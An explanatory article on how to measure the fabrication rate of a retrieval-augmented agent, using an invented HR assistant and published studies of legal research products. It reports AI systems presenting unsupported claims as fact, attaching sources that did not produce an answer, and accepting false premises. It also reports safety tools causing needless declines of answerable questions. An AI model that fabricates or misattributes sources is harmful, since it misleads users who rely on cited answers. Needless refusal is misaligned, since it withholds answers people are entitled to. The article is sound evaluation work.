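# Measuring how often a deployed retrieval agent fabricates, before and after adding a safety tool

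## What a fabrication rate counts

A retrieval agent is a language model that searches a document collection or the web, possibly several times, and answers from what it finds. Companies run such agents over staff handbooks, contracts and support pages. Researchers usually call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Its main attraction is that readers can check an answer against the documents behind it. But the agent sometimes fabricates, meaning it states as fact something those documents do not support. The fabrication rate is the share of queries in a defined set on which it does so. A safety tool is any addition intended to reduce fabrication, such as an instruction to decline to answer or an automatic check of the answer against the text. A team that adds one will want to know whether the fabrication rate falls and by how much.

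Retrieval alone does not bring the rate to zero. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic retrieval, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in retrieval-based legal research tools, contrary to the vendors' claims. "Hallucination" is a looser term than "fabrication", and different authors use it for wrong answers, unsupported answers or both.

### Where an unsupported claim gets in

The agent turns the user's question into a search, reads the passages it receives, and then either searches again or writes an answer. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google engineers, describes this as a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The retrieved sources are all the text the agent receives from its searches while handling one query, and an answer counts as supported only if these sources support it. If the right policy document exists but the search never fetched it,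 the agent had no support for its answer, even if the answer matches the document.

The simplest problem is a missing document, either because nobody wrote the policy down or because nobody uploaded it. No search can then succeed, so the agent should decline by telling the user that the sources do not settle the question. Search can also fail when the document exists, since the agent may word its query badly or retrieve passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact. These failures are hard to spot from outside because the answer still comes with sources. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial RAG products on 1,000 factual questions. Among the questions whose answers were in the documents, 98% of one product's wrong answers cited sources, and all of another's came with retrieved text.

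A language model can also use what it remembers from training to fill gaps in the retrieved text or override it. Sinha and colleagues list overriding the text among the failures of agents that had retrieved the right evidence. Repeated searching makes the problem worse because an unsupported claim from one round can become the premise of the next, and *SoK* warns that such errors reinforce themselves. A scorer should therefore treat a claim as unsupported if it rests only on the agent's own notes or interim summaries, since these are not retrieved sources.

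### Truth, support and citation

A fabrication rate measures only how often the retrieved sources fail to support an agent's claims. People often confuse this with whether the claims are true or whether the cited sources really produced them.

Do Rosario and colleagues discovered by accident that a product can give a correct answer that its source doesn't support. They had collected one web document for each of their 1,000 questions, but 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. They kept those 18 questions as a test and asked each product all of them three times, for 54 trials per product. The product built on Google's Gemini answered in 53 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. An ordinary accuracy score would count all 33 as successes, but they are fabrications because the documents supported none of them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) calls such answers correct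 but ungrounded.

A true answer from memory counts against the agent because the same habit of answering anyway would produce falsehoods about private facts, where a model's memory is far less reliable. A model may well recall the date of a famous battle, but not the dental plan of a company whose handbook was never in its training data. Do Rosario and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, which their test on public facts did not examine. They also work for the vendor of one of the three products, and the test had only 18 questions. The argument still seems plausible, and a team cannot tell in advance which answers from memory will be true.

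A supported claim can also be false. For example, an invented company's HR policy assistant answers staff questions from a collection of policy documents. The collection still includes last year's handbook, which gives 20 days of annual leave, although the company has since raised the allowance to 25. When an employee asks about her leave, the assistant retrieves the old page and answers 20. That answer is wrong, but the page supports it. The fault lies with whoever maintains the collection, and no check of the answer against the retrieved text could catch it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tells annotators that an answer that is "clearly wrong" still passes if the article supports it. It does not, however, excuse an answer that attaches a new date to old information. In one example, a page with a timestamp of 1 August gives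 a share price as today's, and an answer that gives the same price for 8 August is labelled contradicted. By the same reasoning, an assistant that wrote "as of this month, 20 days" from a page dated last year would have added a claim of its own.

It is much harder to establish whether the claim came from the cited source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2025) defines a citation as faithful if the document is among those retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the agent answers Berlin and cites a document that supports this. The output would be the same whether the agent took the answer from the document or produced it from memory and then attached a document that agreed.

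To test the difference, Wallat and colleagues took short statements that one model, Cohere's Command-R+, had made with citations. They added only the words of each statement ("Carl Weathers", for instance) to documents that otherwise gave no reason to cite them, then ran the questions again. When the model repeated its statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was chosen at random, and 57% if the model had earlier rated it relevant but not cited it. The paper's abstract overstates this result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is how often one model cited an altered document, and the share of ordinary citations that lack faithfulness could be quite different. Measuring a fabrication rate doesn't require knowing that share, because a supported answer is still supported however the model reached it.

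### Guesses that the agent marks as guesses

A fabrication presents an unsupported claim as fact. Suppose the hypothetical HR assistant replies that the documents do not cover sabbaticals, but that its guess would be unpaid leave. This reply counts as a decline rather than a fabrication, because the employee learns from it that the sources do not settle the question. She knows the answer is a guess and can ask a person.

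Labelling schemes differ in how they treat hedged errors. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG systems under attack by planted documents, uses separate labels for an incorrect answer given confidently, an incorrect answer given with uncertainty, a list of candidate answers without commitment to one, and a reply with no content. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, annotators ignore the uncertainty phrase and assess only the claim, so the sabbatical guess would count as an error.

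It seems wiser to credit honest warnings than to ignore all hedges, as long as the count is strict about what qualifies as a warning. Such warnings may be exactly what a safety tool adds, and a count that ignores hedges would miss that improvement. But if any hedge earned credit, an agent that opened every answer with "I may be wrong" could reach a rate of zero without getting any better.

### Written rules for the borderline cases

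A team should write down its labelling rules before labelling starts. Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) report that in an early pilot for *MEMERAG*, a multilingual set of labelled RAG answers, agreement among annotators was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement rose to 0.81 after they recast the guidance as a flow chart and added a label for cases too hard to determine. Although the pilots were small (the first used ten English responses) and several things changed at once, the increase was large.

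Inference from the text comes up most often. *An inference counts as supported if it follows clearly and directly from the retrieved sources, by paraphrase or arithmetic for example, without a further assumption.* The annotators for *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and assessing RAG systems, used nearly the same rule. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tests a claim by putting "according to the news article" in front of it and asking whether the result is accurate. In the HR case, a policy of two days' leave a month supports "24 days a year" but not "and unused days carry over". Small additions are easy to miss. In *RAGTruth*, a corpus of nearly 18,000 labelled responses from 2023 models, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) mark "cooked onions" in one answer as unsupported because the recipe has only "onions".

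*A judge may use general knowledge to understand a term, but not to fill in a specific person, date, amount or event.* Chen and colleagues draw a similar line and apply it strictly. One of their articles refers to "Docter" defending a new Toy Story film. The answer calls him Pete Docter, Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, and this is labelled "not mentioned" even though many readers know it is right.

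This severity has a large effect on the count. Niu and colleagues tagged the unsupported passages that might nonetheless be true, and these came to 1,928 of 14,289, or 13%. In the question-answering part of the corpus they were 846 of 2,927, which is 29%. A team that waved such claims through would report less fabrication from the very same responses. (How much lower its rate would be is unclear, because one answer can contain several such passages.)

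A hedge covers only the claim it qualifies, and only if it tells the reader that the claim is a guess or that the sources don't settle it. Suppose the assistant writes "You will probably need your manager's approval, and you must apply eight weeks ahead", and neither claim is in the retrieved sources. The answer is a fabrication because "probably" suggests to the employee that some document supports the first claim, and the second claim has no hedge at all. A standing disclaimer under every answer doesn't change this. An answer also fails if it drops a qualification that the source contains. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) pairs claims that match the strength of a cited passage with versions that overstate it. If the policy is that managers may approve remote work, the answer "managers approve remote work" fails because it overstates the policy.

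When the retrieved documents don't mention X, an agent can accurately say "The documents I found do not mention X". To say "There is no X", it needs a source that rules X out, such as a list explicitly described as complete. Cruz Blandón and colleagues accordingly accept a Hindi answer that the passages mention no gas for treating cancer. Niu and colleagues found unsupported denials in summaries of business records, where models reported a blank field, such as the one for outdoor seating, as a "no". They counted 1,642 such passages. Among GPT-4's 354 errors on that task, 209 were of this kind, so the rule for blank fields determined more than half of its error count.

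A claim that contradicts the sources counts as unsupported. One unsupported claim makes the whole answer a fabrication, although a team can also score each claim separately. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two sentences about the Battle of Gettysburg match the article, but the whole answer fails because a third sentence adds a casualty figure that the article doesn't contain.

### The invented HR assistant in numbers

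The team behind the invented assistant tests it on 400 queries. The policy documents answer 320 of them. The other 80 are gap questions, meaning someone has checked that the collection doesn't contain their answers. The team runs all 400 queries on two versions of the assistant, called arms, one without the safety tool and one with it. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads each response alongside the query and the retrieved sources and decides whether it is a fabrication. Real judges make errors that a team has to correct for, but the invented counts below assume a perfect judge.

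| Invented HR assistant, 400 queries | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answers | 300 | 284 |
| Fabrications on gap questions | 50 | 30 |
| Fabrications on answerable questions | 10 | 6 |
| Right declines | 30 | 50 |
| Needless declines | 10 | 30 |
| Fabrication rate | 60/400 = 15% | 36/400 = 9% |

A decline is needless when the retrieved sources settle the question. In this example, every decline on an answerable question was needless. The tool reduced fabrications by 24, but it also reduced supported answers by 16 and tripled needless declines. Coverage, the share of queries that the agent answers at all, therefore fell from 90% to 80%. Gap questions were a fifth of the queries but accounted for 50 of the 60 fabrications in the arm without the tool. The same agent would have had a lower fabrication rate on a set with fewer gap questions.

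### Stating the quantity in full

The claim "Our agent fabricates 15% of the time" can be checked only if it specifies the queries, the version of the agent, the rule for what counts as fabrication and the period. In the invented example, the rate for the arm without the tool could be defined as the share of the 400 listed HR queries on which the assistant fabricated under the written rules. Each query is asked once in a fresh session between 1 and 5 June, with the assistant's model, instructions, search settings and document collection fixed as they stood on 1 June. The definition for the other arm should differ only by the addition of the tool.

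These details can go wrong even when a team checks them. Do Rosario and colleagues fixed the model behind each product and rechecked their own product's setting before every run. They later found from the logs that an instruction to decline had reached two of the products but never the third, their own, which declined more often than the others anyway. They also found that roughly 1–3% of outcomes on individual questions changed between repeats with nothing altered, which is why the statement should include how many times the team asks each query.

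Once the team has written the rules and stated the quantity to measure, it chooses the queries, collects both arms' responses with their retrieved sources, and has the judge label each response. It then divides the number of fabrications by the number of queries to get each arm's rate, and compares the two rates.

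## Choosing the queries

Without the safety tool, the invented HR assistant's 15% fabrication rate is a weighted average of 62.5% on the gap questions and 3.1% on the answerable ones, so it depends as much on the query set as on the agent.

Smaller differences between queries can also change the hallucination rate. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review in LLRX, a web journal for legal researchers, describes a study that gave three general-purpose models the same legal scenarios set in different cities. The models hallucinated 45% of the time for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

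### From the query log to a test set

A team whose agent is already in use should start with the log of users' questions. Before launch, the questions that staff email to HR are a fair substitute. The log should cover a long enough period to include seasonal questions, such as the many in December about carrying over leave.

The team first removes duplicates and near-duplicates, so that forty wordings of "how much holiday do I get" don't crowd out other questions. It should count how often each question came up, because it will later need to know what users typically ask. Next it removes personal data. HR queries are full of names, illnesses and salaries, and replacing these with invented details of the same kind works better than blanking them out, because a question about sick pay may have no answer without the length of the absence.

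A follow-up question such as "And for part-timers?" can't be understood without the conversation before it, so the team must either store the earlier turns or rewrite the query to stand alone. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Korean financial dialogues, used standalone versions for its searches to avoid the ambiguity. That suits a benchmark built to test judges. A team testing an agent would do better to keep the conversation, because the agent may search badly precisely when the question is vague.

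The team then sorts the queries into strata, which are groups it expects to differ in fabrication rate. Topic is one obvious basis. The others concern what the collection contains and how much work the answer takes, as these invented HR queries illustrate:

| Stratum | Invented query | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable in one step | How many days of annual leave do I get? | Answers from the leave policy |
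| Answerable in several steps | If I transfer to the Dublin office, does my notice period change? | Combines the contract policy with the Irish supplement |
| False premise | How do I carry over all ten of my unused days? | Points out that the policy caps carry-over at five |
| Gap | Does the company pay for eye tests? | Declines, because no document covers eye tests |

A false-premise question assumes something that the collection contradicts. To write one, the team picks a rule from a document, changes it, and asks a question that assumes the changed version. If the collection had no rule on carry-over, the question in the table would instead be a gap question, and the right response would be to decline.

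The team draws queries at random within each stratum, but the strata don't have to be sampled in proportion to traffic. If 5% of real queries are gap questions, a plain random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of them, which is very few for the stratum where most of the fabrication happens. The invented team took 80 instead. With this oversampling, the overall fabrication rate on the test set no longer estimates the rate that users meet, so the team has to reweight the strata to recover it. If the log doesn't contain enough queries for a stratum, the team can write more, but it should mark which ones it wrote.

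Finally, the team excludes from the test every query it used to build or adjust the safety tool. If it wrote the instruction to decline after reading 50 fabricated answers, the tool will probably do well on the queries that produced them, but that is little evidence of how it will do on new ones. Splitting the queries at random is weak protection, because two questions about the same paragraph of a policy can end up in different sets. Cho and colleagues separated their training and test material by institution, so that no organisation's documents appeared in both. A company could separate its queries by policy, for instance by tuning the tool on questions about expenses and travel and testing it on the rest.

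### Proving that an answer is absent

The team can take some gap questions from the log, using those for which HR staff looked for an answer and found none. It can make others by deleting a fact from a copy of the collection. LLRX describes research in which details such as liability caps were redacted from a contract and AI products invented the missing terms.

Gap questions are harder when they are closer to what the documents cover. Nearly any HR assistant can decline a question about the weather in Lisbon. A question about eye tests is harder when the collection has a long page on health insurance, because the search will return that page and the agent can build a plausible answer from it. Cho and colleagues deliberately made their unanswerable cases hard in this way. They chose passages similar in meaning to the question, used an automatic filter to remove any that contained enough information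 to derive the answer, and then had people check the result.

Their check covered a handful of passages per question. A team with a live agent has to show that the answer is missing from the entire collection, which takes more work:

1. One person searches all the documents, including tables, scans and attachments, with every synonym they can think of. They should not rely on the agent's own search, since a fault in that search would make a document look absent when it isn't. They save the search terms.
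2. A second person repeats the search without seeing the first person's notes, and also tries to work the answer out from what the documents do contain. If the benefits page describes its list as complete, for example, then the collection does answer the question about eye tests, and the answer is no.
3. After each update to the collection, someone reruns the saved searches on the documents that changed. A new policy may close a gap. The deletion of an old one may turn an answerable question into a gap question.

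Each query then has a flag showing whether it is a gap, which is also how Do Rosario and colleagues recorded their 18 gaps. A mistaken flag distorts the rates. If a question about eye tests is flagged as a gap, but the agent finds a forgotten appendix that mentions them, its supported answer will lower the apparent fabrication rate on gap questions.

This approach doesn't work for an agent that searches the open web, because nobody can show that an answer doesn't exist there. The team would have to run such an agent on a saved set of pages, or drop the gap stratum and judge each response only against what the agent retrieved.

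### A gap in the collection or a failed search

When an agent answers from memory, it has fabricated, whether the collection lacks the document or the search missed it. Somebody needs to write the missing policy in the first case and repair the search in the second. The distinction also matters when the agent declines. An agent that declines after a failed search has done the right thing with what it had, but the employee still goes without an answer that exists, and a team that counts only needless declines would miss these cases.

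The team therefore needs two labels. The first records whether the collection contains the answer, and the team assigns it before any run. The second records whether the text the agent received in a particular run was enough to answer the query. With 400 queries and two arms, the team would have to read 800 texts, which may be long, to assign the second label, so some automation helps.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) defines when a context, meaning the text given to the model, is sufficient to answer a question, and gives a way to automate that judgment. A context is sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and a text can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. But the text must settle the question. For example, if the question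 is "What country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

Given this definition and one worked example, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. A much cruder method, which checks whether the known correct answer appears anywhere in the text, reached 81%. With so few cases, the better method's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. A company's policy documents may also be easier or harder to label than the public question sets used in the test.

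That is accurate enough to decide which runs a person should read, so that they can skip most of the others. An "insufficient" label on an answerable question suggests a failed search. A "sufficient" label on a gap question suggests that either the two people who searched the collection overlooked something or the labelling model counted a near miss as an answer.

The labels can't replace a judgement of the answer itself, because an agent may receive everything it needs and still add an invented detail. A correct answer also doesn't show that the search worked. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the label was "insufficient". In some of these cases, the model knew the answer from training, guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or made a reasonable inference from partial text. In others, the label was wrong.

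Using these labels as strata can also distort a before-and-after comparison. Some safety tools make the agent search again when its evidence looks thin, so a query can have insufficient context without the tool and sufficient context with it. The "sufficient" groups in the two arms would then contain different queries. It is safer to stratify by whether the collection contains the answer, which is the same for both arms.

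### Reweighting to live traffic

Once the team has a rate for each stratum, it can estimate the rate for any mix of queries by multiplying each stratum's rate by its share of the mix and adding the results. Suppose gap questions make up 5% of what employees ask the invented assistant. Without the tool, the estimated rate is 0.05 × 62.5% + 0.95 × 3.1%, or 6.1%. With the tool, it is 0.05 × 37.5% + 0.95 × 1.9%, or 3.7%.

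| Fabrication rate, invented HR assistant | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gap questions | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Answerable questions | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Test set (20% gap questions) | 15% | 9% |
| Live traffic (5% gap questions) | 6.1% | 3.7% |

So the tool removes 6 fabrications per 100 test queries, but only about 2.4 per 100 real ones. The relative reduction is 40% in both cases, but only because the tool in this example cut both strata by the same proportion. If it had helped only on gap questions, fabrications overall would have fallen by a third on the test set and about a fifth on live traffic.

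Needless declines need reweighting too, and this makes the tool look worse. They rose from 10 to 30, all on the 320 answerable questions. On the test set, the tool therefore added 5 needless declines per 100 queries and removed 6 fabrications. On live traffic, where 95% of questions are answerable, it adds about 6 needless declines per 100 queries and removes 2.4 fabrications. A team might still accept this trade-off if a fabricated answer about parental leave does far more harm than an unnecessary "I don't know", but it should base the decision on the live-traffic figures.

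The test-set figure is the right one for comparing versions of the agent on the same queries, provided that the team states the share of gap questions next to it. The reweighted figure estimates how often employees will encounter a fabrication. Both should come with the rates by stratum, so that readers with different traffic can recalculate the overall rate. If the team doesn't know its live mix, it can honestly report only the rates by stratum.

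The team estimates the 5% by taking a random sample of the log, before removing duplicates, and checking which queries the collection can answer. If it found 10 gap questions among 200 logged queries, the true share could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. The rate without the tool could then be from about 5% to 8.5%, even if the rates by stratum were exact. The calculation also assumes that the test questions in each stratum resemble the live ones. If the team wrote gap questions that are harder than the ones employees ask, the estimate will be too high, and it would be better to base it on the logged gap questions alone.

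### A planned query set for legal research products

A well-documented example of a planned query set comes from law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research products that retrieve legal documents and answer from them. The vendors had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. The team at Stanford and Yale wrote or collected 202 queries in four categories:

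- 80 general research questions, including questions from bar exams
- 70 questions that depend on the jurisdiction or the date, such as those about overturned cases
- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, one of which assumed that a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels

The researchers registered the queries publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them (with one exception), so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions they had already seen the products fail. They reworded some queries slightly during the test to get a factual answer, which leaves a little room for choice, but they had allowed for this in the registration and marked each case. They pasted each query into a new conversation. Three people labelled the responses by hand, and a fourth relabelled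 a sample of 48 using only the written criteria, agreeing with the original labels 85% of the time.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated on 43% of the same queries, meaning that its response made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. This differs from a fabrication rate because a response that faithfully repeats an overruled case counts as hallucinated even though the retrieved text supports it.

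Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have similar rates in the last column, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its vendor's in-house lawyers, whereas the other two products can search case law and statutes. Many of the 202 queries were probably gap questions for it but answerable for its rivals, and it failed to give a complete answer to 62% of the queries. Excluding incomplete responses, it hallucinated on roughly 45% of the remainder, about the same as Westlaw's product, compared with roughly 20% for Lexis+ AI. Because the same queries can test products differently depending on their collections, a team should flag gaps separately for every collection it compares.

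The false-premise questions had the highest accuracy of the four categories. The labelling rules may partly explain this surprising result, because only for these questions did a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources count as correct. But in a 2025 test that LLRX describes, most products went along with leading questions about contract terms that did not exist, and Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions written by people. The first result also rests on only 22 questions, so a team can't assume that its own agent will handle false premises well.

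Magesh and colleagues say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice, because they deliberately chose difficult queries and only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. They add that what people ask depends on how reliable they believe the products are. Similarly, employees at the invented company who get two poor answers about pensions would stop asking about pensions. The 33% for Westlaw matches the upper figure that *SoK* gives for legal research tools, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the 202 queries used to measure it.

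The results are also old. The runs date from March to May 2024, although the peer-reviewed version, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), appeared in April 2025. LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon after the runs on it ended. Newer work suggests that the field has changed since then. LLRX reports that in July 2025 tests by Vals AI, a benchmarking company, three legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, compared with 69% for human lawyers. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required surveying many jurisdictions. LLRX also describes a randomised trial with 127 law students, in which those who used a retrieval-based product produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI.

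Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, now publishes its own tests. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) describes one in which experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal product on 50 complex tasks. He rightly argues that the choice of tasks determines what a good score means, which matters especially when the vendor chooses them. All these studies used different queries and scores from Magesh and colleagues, so we can't use them to work out how far the 17% and the 33% have fallen.

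### What to record for each query

Judges often label responses days after the run, so the team has to save the retrieved sources. For each query in each arm, the team should record:

- every search the agent made, in order and in its exact wording
- the text that each search returned, exactly as the model received it, after any cutting or reordering
- the name and version of each document that the text came from
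- the versions of the model, the instructions, the search settings and the safety tool, with the date and time
- the final response with its citations, and, if the tool rewrites answers, the draft from before the rewrite
- the agent's own notes and interim summaries, stored apart from the retrieved text so that no judge mistakes them for sources

A list of document titles is a poor substitute for the text the model received. If the invented assistant retrieves a 60-page handbook but the search passes only three paragraphs to the model, a judge who opens the handbook may find support on page 41 for a claim that the assistant made up. Magesh and colleagues had a similar problem. The legal products showed which documents they had retrieved but not which passages the model had received, so for some errors the researchers could not determine whether the search had left out the key passage or the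 model had failed to use it.

Versions matter because documents change between the run and the labelling. Suppose the assistant answers "20 days" from the company's leave page on 3 June, and the company corrects the page to 25 days on 10 June. A judge who checks the live page on 12 June will mark the answer as a fabrication, although the page supported it when the assistant read it.

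## Scoring claims, answers and refusals

After saving each response with the text the agent received, the team has to decide whether to count unsupported claims or the answers that contain them, and how to score queries the agent declined. These choices can determine whether a safety tool looks like an improvement.

### Claims and whole answers

A claim is the smallest factual statement that someone can check on its own against the sources. The claim-level rate is the share of all claims in the agent's answers that are unsupported. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one unsupported claim. Both rates also have a strict form, which counts only claims that the sources contradict, not those that the sources don't mention.

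Suppose an employee asks the hypothetical HR assistant what happens to her pay if she is off sick. It replies, "You get full pay for ten weeks and half pay after that. You need a doctor's note after five days, and HR will phone you every week." The retrieved policy has the same pay terms but requires a note after seven days and contains nothing about phone calls.

| Claim in the invented answer | Label |
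|---|---|
| Sick employees get full pay for the first ten weeks | Supported |
| They get half pay after ten weeks | Supported |
| They need a doctor's note after five days | Contradicted |
| HR phones them every week | Not mentioned |

This answer has a claim-level rate of 50% and a strict claim-level rate of 25%. It fails both answer-level rules. If the phone calls had been its only error, it would have failed only the ordinary rule.

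Strict rates help a team find causes, because a contradicted claim shows that the agent had relevant text and departed from it. But they are a poor headline figure for a safety tool. The invented assistant did most of its fabricating on gap questions, where the sources usually contain nothing to contradict, so a strict rate would miss most of the fabrications.

The fabrication rate is an answer-level measure. This suits an HR assistant because if one invented sentence makes an employee miss a deadline, the accurate sentences around it do little to help. It also takes less work to measure, because a judge can stop reading at the first unsupported claim.

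### Splitting an answer and checking the pieces

For a claim-level rate, a person or a language model has to turn each answer into a list of claims:

1. Set aside sentences that state no fact, such as greetings and offers of further help, and guesses that the agent has clearly marked as guesses.
2. Break the remaining text into statements with one fact each. Replace every pronoun with the thing it refers to, and repeat any condition that applies, so that each statement makes sense alone.
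3. Compare each statement with all the retrieved sources, since the support for a single claim may be spread over two documents. Label it supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. Count the labels for each answer, and keep the list of claims so that someone else can check it.

Most of the problems come from the second step, splitting the answer into claims. If the policy grants unpaid leave after a year's service and the assistant says so, a careless split may drop the condition and produce the claim "employees can take unpaid leave". A judge could then mark a faithful answer as overstated. This is more likely with some splitting methods, such as RefChecker, mentioned by Das and colleagues, which writes every claim as a subject, a predicate and an object, with no obvious place for a condition.

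Splitting an answer into claims can also hide a fabrication. Suppose the assistant writes "Because you moved to Dublin, your notice period is eight weeks." The sources may confirm both facts without connecting them, so both claims pass even though the "because" is unsupported. A false-premise question causes a similar problem. If an employee asks how to carry over ten days of leave and the assistant tells her to fill in a form by December, the split may yield only a claim about the form. That claim passes because the form exists, and nobody checks the false claim it implies, that she can carry over ten days.

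The number of claims in an answer depends partly on how the scorer chooses to split it. "You get 25 days of paid annual leave" could be one claim or two (that there are 25 days, and that they are paid). A finer split produces more claims and can change the fabrication rate even when the answers stay the same. Padding can change the rate as well. If an assistant starts every reply by restating the policy's title and date, it adds two easy supported claims each time and lowers its claim-level rate. Vague claims, such as "the company offers generous support to new parents", are hard to split or check because it is unclear what text would contradict them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, cite responses with several vague claims as one reason why hallucination is hard to define and measure.

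The team should split answers into claims the same way in both arms, without telling the splitter which arm an answer came from. The judge should see the whole answer as well as the list of claims, to have a chance of noticing a condition dropped in splitting or a false causal link between claims.

### How length drives the two rates apart

An answer passes only if all its claims are supported, so longer answers have more chances to fail. Suppose each claim has the same probability c of being unsupported, and that errors in different claims are independent. A single claim is then supported with probability 1 − c, and all M claims in an answer are supported with probability (1 − c)^M. The answer fails with probability

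1 − (1 − c)^M.

When c times M is small, this is roughly c × M, so doubling the length nearly doubles the failure rate.

| Claims per answer | c = 1% | c = 3% | c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.1% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 45.6% | 64.2% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If a search fetches the wrong policy, several claims in the same answer are likely to be wrong. This clustering lowers the answer-level rate for a given number of bad claims, because they fall in fewer answers. If all answers have the same number of claims, the answer-level rate can range from c, when every claim in each bad answer is bad, to c × M, when no answer has more than one bad claim.

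Answer length matters for a before-and-after test because many safety tools change it. Suppose a tool cuts answers from ten claims to five but leaves the claim-level rate at 2%. Under the formula, the answer-level rate would fall from 18.3% to 9.6%. Employees would see fewer fabricated answers, but they would also get half as much information, and an instruction to be brief might have worked just as well. The team should report the average number of claims per answer in each arm, at least for a sample of answers, so that readers can spot this.

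### Both rates in eight legal systems

The study by Das and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how much the two rates can differ. They examined eight RAG systems, combining two search methods with four language models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B). The search methods were BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which uses a neural network to compare meanings. The systems answered 317 questions, 149 in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

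| System, on the GDPR questions | Claims per answer | Claims unsupported | Answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% |
| E5 with Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

By this measure, 98.5% of the claims made by BM25 with GPT-5 were supported, yet one in five of its answers contained an unsupported claim. E5 with GPT-4 had the same share of answers with an unsupported claim, but twice the share of unsupported claims, because its answers were much shorter.

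The paper also reports the number of unsupported claims in each answer. These add up to 51 across 149 answers for BM25 with GPT-5, and 33 for E5 with GPT-4. BM25 with GPT-5 has the better claim-level rate only because it made about 2,670 claims in total, while E5 with GPT-4 made about 1,030. The extra claims are an advantage only if readers wanted the additional detail.

Dividing 51 by 2,670 gives 1.9%, slightly more than the published 1.5%, probably because the published figure is an average of the rates for each answer. An answer with two claims then counts as much as one with forty. Either method is defensible, but a team should state which it used.

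At the pooled rate of 3.2%, the formula correctly predicts that 20% of the answers from E5 with GPT-4 would fail. For BM25 with GPT-5, it predicts 29%, well above the actual 20%. Half of that system's 30 failed answers contained more than one unsupported claim, so its errors were clustered. Its answers also varied greatly in length, which the formula doesn't account for. Length alone doesn't explain the failure rates in the table, since E5 with GPT-5 wrote about half as much as BM25 with GPT-5 but failed far more often.

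The researchers then gave six systems, excluding the two with Mixtral, 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert. On the expert's GDPR questions, answers from BM25 with GPT-5 shrank to an average of 5.2 claims. The system's claim-level rate rose almost fivefold to 7.2%, while its answer-level rate rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%. A team reporting only one rate would have concluded either that the system had become much worse or that it had barely changed.

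The new questions seem to have reproduced the main trends less well than Das and colleagues conclude. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest answer-level rate on the original civil-code questions, at 8.3%, but its rate rose to 33.8% on the expert's questions, the same as E5 with Llama 3.1 8B. Both systems with GPT-4 stayed below 10%.

The results on false-premise questions changed even more. One such question asked how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. BM25 with GPT-5 made unsupported claims on none of the 13 false-premise questions in the original set, but on 31% of the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32% of those about the civil code. The score of 0 out of 13 is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter. It is less clear that false-premise questions are harder than others.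 On the GDPR, the system failed on them roughly twice as often as on other questions. On the civil code, it failed on them about as often as on general research questions, and less often than on simple factual questions, where it failed 57% of the time.

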